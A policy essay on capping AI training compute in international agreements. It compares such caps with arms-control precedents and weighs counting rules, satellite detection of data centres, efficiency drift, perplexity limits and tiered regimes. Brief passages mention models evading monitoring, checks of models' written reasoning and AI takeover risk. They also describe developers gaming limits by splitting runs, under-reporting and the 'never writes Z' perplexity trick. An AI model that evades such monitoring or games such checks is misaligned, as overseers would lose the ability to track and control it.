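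Moscow also had six months' warning and no doubt about what had happened. The treaty was weak by then. It would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it, and it prescribed no penalty that the Soviet Union had to impose or be seen to back down from. By holding back, Soviet leaders could present the United States as the side that had broken the agreement. They also hoped for a larger agreement. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had come close to agreeing on deep cuts at Reykjavik in October, and they signed a treaty banning a class of missiles in December 1987.

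Lebovic's account of the Cold War emphasizes this change in relations. American critics had warned that the Soviet Union could double or triple the power of its land-based missiles by exceeding the SALT II limits. They stopped worrying about comparisons of missile power once Moscow accepted on-site inspections and reductions, even though, he writes, the structure of the Soviet force had not changed significantly. This is one scholar's interpretation, but like the Iranian record, it suggests that governments respond to the crossing of a limit largely according to what they think it means.

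### From weapons to compute

These two cases show that states can exceed a precise limit, by accident or on purpose, without a crisis, and that a war can come years after a crossing for reasons that go well beyond it. Two cases are too few to show how often either happens, and too much else differed between them to show whether a sharp limit is more dangerous than a graduated one. They are also not a representative sample of agreements with numerical limits, which also include the London Naval Treaty of 1930 on warships and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 on the size of nuclear tests.

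Whether crossing a compute limit would resemble SALT II or Iran depends partly on what governments believe about AI. They can wait if they think a larger model matters no more than one extra bomber, but they have a reason to act early, as Israel did, if they think it could give a rival a decisive advantage.

Uranium is also easier to limit than compute because inspectors can weigh a stockpile of it, and weigh it again if someone disputes the result. They could also tell 130.1 tonnes of heavy water from 130. A training run leaves no such stockpile, so inspectors would have to meter the compute as it was used or reconstruct the total from records. The number of centrifuges, which the 2015 deal limited separately, is a closer equivalent of the stock of chips.

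Each step toward weapons-grade uranium takes less work than the one before, while each tenfold increase in training compute takes more. A country that has enriched uranium to 20% can reach weapons grade with only a small fraction of the work it has already done. A developer that has used 10^24 FLOP needs nine times that amount in additional compute to reach 10^25. A developer that stops just below a compute cap therefore still has most of the work ahead of it if it wants to train a model with ten times the compute. This gives other states more warning than they would have with uranium, unless the developer has a very large cluster.

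A state that exceeds a limit on uranium or heavy water can ship out the surplus, as Iran did to resolve its 2016 breaches, but a developer that exceeds a compute cap cannot undo the extra computation. It can delete the finished model, but other governments would have to trust that nobody had kept a copy.

Uranium also has a gap between peaceful and military enrichment levels that compute lacks. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr runs on fuel enriched to 4.5%, weapons use about 90%, and there are few peaceful uses for anything above 20%. Negotiators could argue about a limit of 3.67%, but a country that enriched to 60% would find it hard to justify as peaceful. A training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP might produce a dangerous system or an ordinary commercial chatbot, and inspectors could not tell which from the amount of compute alone.

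## How well does a compute figure measure what states fear?

States would cap compute because they fear what a model trained with a lot of it might do. A cap addresses that fear only if inspectors can count the operations in a training run and the same total means roughly the same danger from year to year.

### Which operations belong in the count

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Predicting one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations (FLOP) per parameter, and learning from one takes about six. Pre-training this model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

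The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Each token takes eight operations per parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it, so 2.5 trillion tokens add 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Part of the pre-training text came from an older model with 400 billion parameters, which used 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate it. The engineers also abandoned their first attempt at pre-training halfway through.

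| Operations | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Writing the synthetic data | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| The abandoned run | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.34 × 10^25 |
| Training the older model | 3.6 × 10^25 | 4.94 × 10^25 |

Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, this developer is well within the limit, slightly over it or almost five times over it, depending on the definition. California's SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which gives 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which takes the total past 10^25.

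An abandoned training run adds nothing to the finished model, so counting its compute toward the limit punishes a developer for bad luck. But if abandoned runs don't count, a developer can call a run abandoned, keep a saved copy of the half-trained model and start a "new" run from that copy. A rule could prevent this by counting any run whose saved copies went into the final model.

Distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher), can pass on much of the teacher's ability for a small fraction of the compute. Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would put nearly every student of a large model over the cap, including some weak ones. If the rule leaves that compute out, the total is a poor guide to what the student can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let people keep using models from before the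 agreement, even those far above its cap of 10^24 FLOP, so teachers would remain available unless other rules restricted distillation.

The computation a model performs for its users raises a similar problem. If the invented model writes a trillion tokens a day, it performs 2 × 10^23 operations a day. If these counted, a model that stood at 8.0 × 10^24 after reinforcement learning would reach 10^25 in ten days simply because it was popular, which would be absurd. But a figure that leaves out use misses computation that can add to capability, since many recent models give better answers when they work on a question for longer, and their answers can become training data for the next model.

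Negotiators could accept almost any of these definitions if everyone used the same one and they chose the number to fit it. A cap of 10^25 is looser if it counts only the final pre-training run than if it counts everything, so a government could concede a lot by agreeing to the number before the definition.

Even with a shared definition, states would still have to agree on what counts as one operation. Chips can work with numbers stored in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so an inspector who knows how many chips ran and for how long, but not which format they used, could misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two. US export controls multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. A treaty could use the same weighting.

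Even careful observers without access to a developer's records can be wrong by more than that. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, had guessed that Anthropic pre-trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26. In a comment under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov concluded that these probably included some of the Opus models. He now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit operations, a smaller model and about half the hardware he had assumed. If he is right, his first estimate was at least three times too high for those models.

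### Which data centres can outsiders find?

Inspectors can only count the operations of chips they know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten divide enforcement into monitoring declared facilities, tracking new chips and finding undeclared facilities. They expect the first two to remain possible even under a low cap, because inspectors can monitor chips one by one and only a handful of companies can make them. They expect efforts to find undeclared facilities to fail first as the cap is lowered.

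Their dividing line is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or chips with the combined computing power of 10,000 H100s. A facility that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller facilities, since perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

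The 10-megawatt line rests largely on one test. Joshua Clymer built an automated classifier for satellite images, which recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all of those below, though there were only four. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that this does not establish the smallest facility anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. Deliberate concealment makes data centres of every size harder to detect.

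Sales records account for more chips than satellite images do. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located facilities containing only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the untraced 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

At 40% of rated speed, 10,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in under three days, 10^25 in 29 days and 10^26 in about 290 days. A facility half that size, and so below the line, takes six days, 58 days and 19 months to reach the same totals. Satellites would therefore help substantially in enforcing a cap of 10^26, much less with a cap of 10^25, and hardly at all with 10^24. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute still chose 10^24 because it gave more weight to the danger of setting the cap too high. Its rules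 begin at 16 H100s, and it accepts that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters that small.

### Better methods move the danger

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, compute goes about 15 times as far after 18 months (6^1.5), so a run of 10^25 FLOP can do what would have taken about 1.5 × 10^26 at the start. A developer could therefore comply with a cap of 10^25 FLOP and still train a model that the negotiators had meant to rule out.

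The cap would have to fall to keep excluding the same models. The table shows where a cap that began at 10^25 FLOP would need to be at sixfold a year and at threefold, the rate from an older study that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites. The institute says recent progress looks much faster than threefold.

| Time since the cap began | Equivalent cap, threefold a year | Equivalent cap, sixfold a year |
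|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 18 months | 1.9 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

As algorithms improve, inspectors also have to find smaller data centers. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 9,600 H100s running for a month, which is close to the size that satellites can pick out. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, then eighteen months later about 660 H100s could do equivalent work in the same time.

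These are extrapolations from an average over many tests of ability. A particular dangerous skill might appear well before or after the average would suggest, and the trend in the average may itself be changing. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) finds, using figures from 13 of OpenAI's models, that one standard measure of training progress has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. More compute could account for some of that acceleration. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that measures of what the models can do have not sped up to match, and that researchers disagree about why.

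The most direct evidence that compute no longer tracks capability comes from figures on Anthropic's Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them considerably less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning. A government that watched only for runs above 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, would have missed these models.

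IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, also thinks a threshold of 10^26 can miss quite capable models. In his view, it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point for California's law but has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

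David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, would raise costs for smaller developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times that threshold. His estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures for most of its models, though its strongest may well have used more compute. Nesov guesses that one of the strongest, Claude Fable 5.0, used 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

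The implications for a treaty are disputed. backslashN calls the disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since a developer outside the monitored system might need far fewer chips than the designers of those agreements assumed. Nesov replies that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a comparable model still needs about 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy 10,000 H100s for more than nine months. On his numbers, a hidden project could not easily match today's best models. But if the requirement falls sixfold a year, it will reach 10^25 FLOP in about 15 months, and the same chips could then do the work in a month.

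Drift also affects the balance between two countries that both comply. If one country's methods are a year ahead, its training run at the cap is equivalent to a run by its rival with six times as much compute. This advantage would not appear in the compute records.

### Would another measure do better?

If better methods make compute a poor measure, states could limit a quantity that reflects those methods. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute and also when it finds a better method, so it would reflect progress that a count of operations misses.

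The measure is calculated from the probability that the model assigned to each token that came next. OpenAI calls it log-perplexity, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. If the scale uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.69 corresponds to assigning the right token a probability of one half on average. Pachocki does not know what the new capabilities will be, and he expects that checking such models for dangerous behaviour will become harder.

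He therefore proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers would then move on to the next limit. Each limit is thus a bright line with a condition for lifting it. He proposed this for companies, but the reasoning would also apply to states.

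In his reply, Kaplan welcomed the idea of coordinating but objected to using loss as the measure, because loss depends only on pre-training and reinforcement learning can later add a great deal of ability without changing it. His evidence includes the scores of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. The figures below come from Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

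| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital cautions that the scores came from tests with different settings, so small gaps may mean little, but the different settings are unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

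The pattern is similar over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later stages of training. Since GPT-5.3 the loss has been falling quickly again. A limit on pretraining loss would therefore have been nearly useless against the progress of 2023 to 2025 but fairly useful against the progress of 2026, and nobody could have known this in advance.

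Kaplan's larger worry is that limiting pre-training would give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller models, which he thinks could make the models less safe. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights a second problem from Kaplan's reply, that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

This objection applies in full to a compute cap that covers only pre-training. If the cap covers all training, a developer that uses more compute for reinforcement learning has less left for pre-training, so the loophole is much smaller. Such a cap would catch a switch to reinforcement learning, which a loss limit would miss, but only the loss limit would catch a better pre-training method. Neither would catch a better method of reinforcement learning. Pachocki left room for other measurements alongside loss,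 and states could likewise adopt both limits, though they would then have more to measure and argue about.

Loss is also easier to dispute than compute. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and makes them look closer to any limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. Davidmanheim objects that people who seek a common rule in good faith do not leave the other side to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. A rival government could see such an omission as deliberate.

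Developers could also manipulate perplexity deliberately. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives no probability to a letter that does occur. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler versions might pass, and with some unusual training methods it may be unclear whether the developer is cheating. A chip count is a much cruder measure, but a developer cannot easily disguise it by changing how a model writes.

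Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit, as an incomplete first standard that others could improve. They worry more that researchers would keep making discoveries that the limit barred them from using. If the limit then lapsed, or one company broke it, this unused progress could be applied almost at once, and anyone who stole it could apply it sooner. Less unused progress would build up under a compute cap, because developers can apply each new method to runs below the cap, but unused chips would build up instead. Under either limit, a state that left after three years could advance faster than one that left after three months, and its rivals would know that.

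Kaplan would rather directly measure what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with independent auditors inside the companies checking the results. These measures are closer to what governments fear than a compute figure is. But finished models can only be tested after training, and a treaty's limits may need to apply before then. Letting a rival power's inspectors into a national programme is also a bigger step than letting auditors into a company.

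### Moving the number or holding the methods still

A compute cap that never changes keeps all its value as a focal point, but it gradually stops excluding the models it was meant to exclude. If methods become six times more efficient each year, the cap would have to fall tenfold about every 15 months to keep excluding models of the same capability. The cap's authority rests on the expectation that it will stay fixed, and each revision would weaken that expectation. Governments that have just seen the cap change have good reason to think it can change again, including upwards if a powerful member wants it to.

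Revising a cap is also harder than revising a legal trigger, because a lower cap would prohibit training runs that were previously lawful, and some country will have been planning one.

The members would also disagree about how far to move the cap. After two years, the equivalent of an original cap of 10^25 is 1.1 × 10^24 at the threefold annual rate and 2.8 × 10^23 at the sixfold rate. The companies hold the best evidence about which rate is right, and a country with unusually good methods would gain by not disclosing them. McCandlish accepted that publishing even rough figures for Anthropic's compute put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

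Negotiators could avoid repeated bargaining by writing reductions in the cap into the treaty at the start, for example 10^25 FLOP on signature and 10^24 after 15 months. States can form expectations around a published timetable much as they can around a single number, and steps of a power of ten are easy to remember. The Montreal Protocol set dated cuts and lets its members tighten them by a vote that binds even those who opposed the change. But a timetable for compute would have to predict the pace of research, and it could not run for long, because one more step would bring the cap to 10^23, which 16 H100s can reach in six months.

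The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would instead try to slow the development of new methods. Its draft agreement combines a low compute cap with restrictions on research. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Monitors would probably check these runs against a whitelist of algorithms that existed before the agreement, and using a newer algorithm would be a violation. If a model made before the agreement already exceeds the cap, developers could train it further with at most 10^23 FLOP. This limit matters because Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training of existing models could by itself produce an AI researcher better than any human.

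The cap starts low, at 10^24 FLOP, partly because the institute expects one or two years to pass before any such agreement takes effect, and by then a training run of that size will produce a more capable model. Members could exempt particular uses from the cap, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

Research restrictions could ease the conflict between relevance and stability even if they worked imperfectly. If they cut progress from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year, a cap would need a tenfold revision every five or six years instead of every 15 months, which is slow enough for each number to become familiar. The restrictions would also protect the lower threshold. An unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP could match a run at the original cap after about two and a half years if progress were sixfold a year, but only after more than eleven years if it were 1.5-fold.

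Enforcement is difficult. A whitelist works on runs that monitors can see, but someone can develop a new method on a small scale, write it down in a few pages and keep it until a large cluster is available. Scientists would also resist, with some justification, because the same research makes ordinary software cheaper and better. The institute expects verification to become harder if AI systems that can do AI research spread widely, since a ban would then have to be enforced against everyone who had a copy.

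## What do tiered limits change?

Most proposals to cap training compute also set a lower tier, in which developers may train a model only after registering the run, getting a licence or admitting inspectors. This tier could give other governments earlier warning of a large run, but it also adds a boundary that developers can break, dodge or argue about.

### Four proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* compares the thresholds in four proposals. Two are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and the "Compute Pause Button" from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. The third is *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The fourth is *Keep the Future Human*, which Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in 2023 and revised in 2025.

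| Proposal | Cap on training | Lower tier | Further training of an existing model | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | None | No separate limit | None set |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 | Banned above 10^23 | Clusters above 16 H100s only in monitored facilities |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^25 | Licence if it makes the model more capable | Licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
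| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | Registration from 10^25 | Counts towards the model's total | Permission from 10^18 FLOP/s, ban on running a model above 10^20 |

The cap in the first row is tentative. *How to Catch a GPU*, which shares an author with that proposal, lists the cap as 10^25, but the proposal gives that figure only as an example of a ceiling regulators might choose.

The speed limits can matter more than the caps. About 10,000 H100s running at their full rating can perform 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% of that speed, they would take nearly eight years to reach the 10^27 FLOP cap in *A Narrow Path*. A state that wanted to break the cap sooner would first have to build or link a larger cluster, which others might notice.

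### One run under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer plans to train a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 500 H100s. At 40% of rated speed, the run would take 29 days. It would cost about $500,000, based on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figure of around $1 million for 10^24 FLOP.

Under the Compute Pause Button, the run is a twentieth of the cap, so the developer can simply start it. The proposal would already have required the chips to be listed in a global registry and the buyers' identities to be checked.

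*A Narrow Path* would not require a training licence either, since the total is far below 10^25 FLOP. But 500 H100s have a combined rated speed of 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, five times the level at which a cluster needs a licence. A separate brief from the campaign group ControlAI also proposes licences for AI applications, with automatic approval for those very similar to ones already licensed.

The run is below both of Aguirre's lower thresholds. However, Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* add tiers based on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is. A developer must register a system that is strong in two of these respects, and must get its safety plan approved before training one that is strong in all three. These duties apply regardless of how much compute the developer uses. The added tiers cover dangerous models that a compute threshold would miss, but the developer has to guess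 before training what the model will be able to do.

Aguirre's way of counting compute could also change the result. If the new model learns from an older model's output, he adds the older model's training compute to the total. If the older model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the developer would have to register a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is by far the strictest, because the run is 50 times its lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Before training starts, the developer's government must report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, and provide all the training code and data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the facility and check that the code uses only approved techniques. Both countries' inspectors must agree in writing before training can begin, and either side can demand changes. During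 the run, the inspectorate can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

Now suppose the developer uses the same 5 × 10^23 FLOP to further train DeepSeek-R1, whose original training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prohibit this, because it is five times their limit for further training. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence if the training made the model more capable. Aguirre would count 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which is still too little to require registration on compute alone.

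### What do the lower tiers add?

With a single cap of 10^24 FLOP, foreign governments might first hear of a run when it exceeded the limit. If the developer has to declare its plans, inspectors can compare those plans with the actual run. Suppose the 500-chip run has reached 7 × 10^23 FLOP and is still going. The developer has overshot its declared total by 40% but would need another 17 days to reach the cap. Inspectors can ask for an explanation before any government has to decide whether to punish a breach.

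The notice has to come before training starts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could go from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so a report filed when a run reached 10^22 would give almost no warning.

Tiers would also bring the two governments into regular contact. Their inspectors would work at the same sites, read the same records and sign the same approvals. By the time a run approached the cap, the governments would have a shared record of it, which should help with the coordination problem Hoffman and colleagues described.

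It is less clear that tiers soften the cap. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the lower tier should make accidental violations rarer, but it would not make them less serious. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set the ban at 100 times the lower threshold. A developer that plans a run just below 10^25 FLOP and uses 50% more compute than planned has failed to get a licence or to register, but is still far below the prohibited level.

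Models trained in the middle tier could also show whether the cap is set at the right level. Scher and colleagues want the inspectorate to test these models and adjust the thresholds if methods are improving despite the research restrictions. An agreement with only a cap would need another source for this information. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests an expert panel, which could revise the cap when a model matched earlier performance with less compute.

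*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements, and they generally agreed that there should be different types of threshold, each with its own purpose. But the survey was about when an AI system needs more risk assessment or safety measures, not how rival states should limit each other. The experiments with intermediate targets are closer to a treaty situation, and they support tiers only mildly.

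### How can a lower tier cause trouble?

A developer that fails to report a run of 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP has broken the agreement, though the run costs only about $11,000. Scher and colleagues' draft may treat this more harshly than they intended, because under one of its definitions, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This presumption is sensible for a hidden cluster approaching the cap, but the offender near 10^22 FLOP could be a graduate student who misread the rules. A lower tier reduces the risk of a crisis only if governments treat a missing report as much less serious than a run over the cap.

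Approvals could also cause disputes, because either government could delay a run on the other's territory and the draft sets no deadline for a decision. *Article IV*, another version of the same provisions, treats 30 days without a reply as approval, but the inspectorate can extend that period repeatedly, subject to appeal. Even a single 30-day wait would double the length of the 500-chip project.

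Developers would also have to show their code and data to inspectors from a rival power. The draft requires a log of who looks at what and forbids inspectors from taking storage devices away, but inspectors could still remember useful ideas. Governments might accept such inspections for university projects but refuse them for military ones, which worry their rivals most.

The draft's exemptions would ease the burden, because the inspectorate could presume approval for uses such as medical technology. But they would also give developers a reason to describe general research as medical.

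### Bunching just below the line

When duties begin at a certain number, some people stay just below it. Economists call the resulting cluster bunching. In France, for example, companies with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council and share profits with staff, among other duties. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen counted 416 manufacturing firms with 49 employees and only 160 with 50.

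Some of those firms were probably larger than they claimed. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues compared the figures companies reported to the tax authorities with social security records, and concluded that much of the bunching came from under-reporting. Under compute limits, a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP to avoid paperwork does little harm, but one that reports that total and uses 5 × 10^23 defeats the purpose of the tier. Inspectors who saw only the reported totals could not tell the two apart.

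Military exercises offer a closer comparison, because the parties are rival states. Under the Vienna Document, an agreement among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a state must generally give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops. It must invite observers if there are at least 13,000. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, but Western estimates were several times higher, with some reaching 100,000. Belarus announced 12,800 for its part of the next Zapad, in 2021. The thresholds apply to troops under a single command, so a state can stay below them on paper by describing one large exercise as several smaller ones.

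Two announcements are much weaker evidence than the French data, and nobody knows how many troops Russia would have declared without the observation threshold. The lower tier was still somewhat useful because other governments knew when and where the exercises would take place. Belarus also invited some foreign observers in 2017. An exemption did more damage than the threshold, because states need not give advance notice of an exercise if the troops themselves have no warning of it. In February 2014, Russia held such an exercise with about 150,000 troops while its forces were seizing Crimea.

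A developer could likewise split 5 × 10^23 FLOP into 51 runs, each just under 10^22. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly prevents this because its definition of a training run includes large searches, in which a developer trains many versions of a model with different settings. Fifty-one small models are also unlikely to be as capable as a single large model. But small experiments are a good way to discover better methods, so splitting could still help a developer get around the agreement.

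The clearest bunching in AI so far is in chip design. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of fast chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at exactly 600, so the company made a version for China, the A800, with a rate of 400. A year later the United States dropped that test and set a limit of 4,800 on a scale of computing performance. Nvidia's best gaming card scored about 5,300, and the company soon made a version for China that scored about 4,700.

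There is no comparable evidence that developers adjust their training runs to stay below legal thresholds. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below California's threshold, but this alone does not show that the company was avoiding the law. A company trying only to avoid the law would stop just short of the threshold, and some of these models were well below it. Anthropic also wants a lower threshold. Efficient training saves money with or without a legal threshold. At the institute's rough price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million, far more than publishing some safety information should cost.

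To find bunching, researchers would need accurate compute totals for many models. They could then look for an excess of models just below 10^26 FLOP and a gap just above it, neither of which existed before the law. Developers rarely publish these totals, and outside estimates that are wrong by a factor of two or three would hide the pattern.

A ban would give developers a much stronger reason than California's rules do to stop just below the threshold. Developers that did so would be complying, but there would be many close calls. If a developer stopped at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP under a cap of 10^24, an inspector who overestimated its total by 2% would wrongly accuse it of a violation.

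### More places to start slicing

A state could use salami tactics on the tiers. It might file reports late for runs just over 10^22 FLOP, then withhold some of the training data, and later start a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP without waiting for approval. Each breach is less serious than exceeding the cap, so none seems worth a confrontation. Iran abandoned the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal in a similar series of steps.

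Yet a state can also prepare to break a single cap in small steps, and without a lower tier other states may not notice. It could build larger clusters and practise on larger runs without having to tell anyone until it reached the cap. With tiers, rivals would at least have a record of late reports and missing data. They might not act on it, but a breach would be less likely to surprise them.

Exemptions are a less visible way to weaken the limits. If the inspectorate allows a medical model to use 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the next applicant can cite that decision and ask for 2 × 10^24. Under the draft, the United States and China can each veto an exemption, which should slow this down unless they start trading favours. The head of the inspectorate can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries agree to keep it. Either country can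 therefore block a lasting increase in the limits, but it can also block a lasting reduction that the other thinks urgent.

One lower tier with light duties is probably worth these risks, because it gives early notice, which is valuable and hard to get otherwise. The case for more tiers is weaker, because they would give governments more rules to argue about and more minor breaches to overlook, while most of the useful warning would come from the first lower tier.

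### Limits without steps

Tiered limits still have sharp thresholds. Chips could instead receive permission to compute in small instalments, which Keep the Future Human calls metered training. If each permission covered 10^22 FLOP, the 500-chip developer would need 50 of them, or about one every 14 hours. If the developer tried to continue beyond its approved total, the chips would stop when the current instalment ran out. Metered training needs secure hardware that does not yet exist, and Scher and colleagues consider two to five years a reasonable estimate for developing it.

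An agreement could also limit the share of a company's compute that goes to research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies use a smaller share of their compute for capabilities research, meaning any work that helps make AI more capable. This includes training new models, testing better methods and preparing data.

| Use of compute | Without the policy | With the policy |
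|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first row includes a little customer use that feeds back into training. In a blog post of the same title, the two authors roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for very rapid progress once AI systems do most AI research. They say a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable. They are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

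A 15% cap is still a sharp limit, but a company that uses 16% for two weeks has done only slightly more research than allowed, and it could compensate by using 14% for the next two weeks. It would keep what it learned from the extra research, but no single run would have become illegal. Regulators could also tighten the cap one percentage point at a time, without having to find the next round number.

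Tiered limits shift the difficulty from measuring total compute to classifying how it is used. Each company would log every job on its chips, convert hours on different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers. It would publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The company would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects from the second category. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

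Dean and Larsen accept that companies determined to cheat could get around their basic method, for example by renting computers that the audit did not cover or by calling capabilities research something else. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6 percentage points of a company's compute, one that reported 15%, the limit, might be using 21%, or two-fifths more than allowed.

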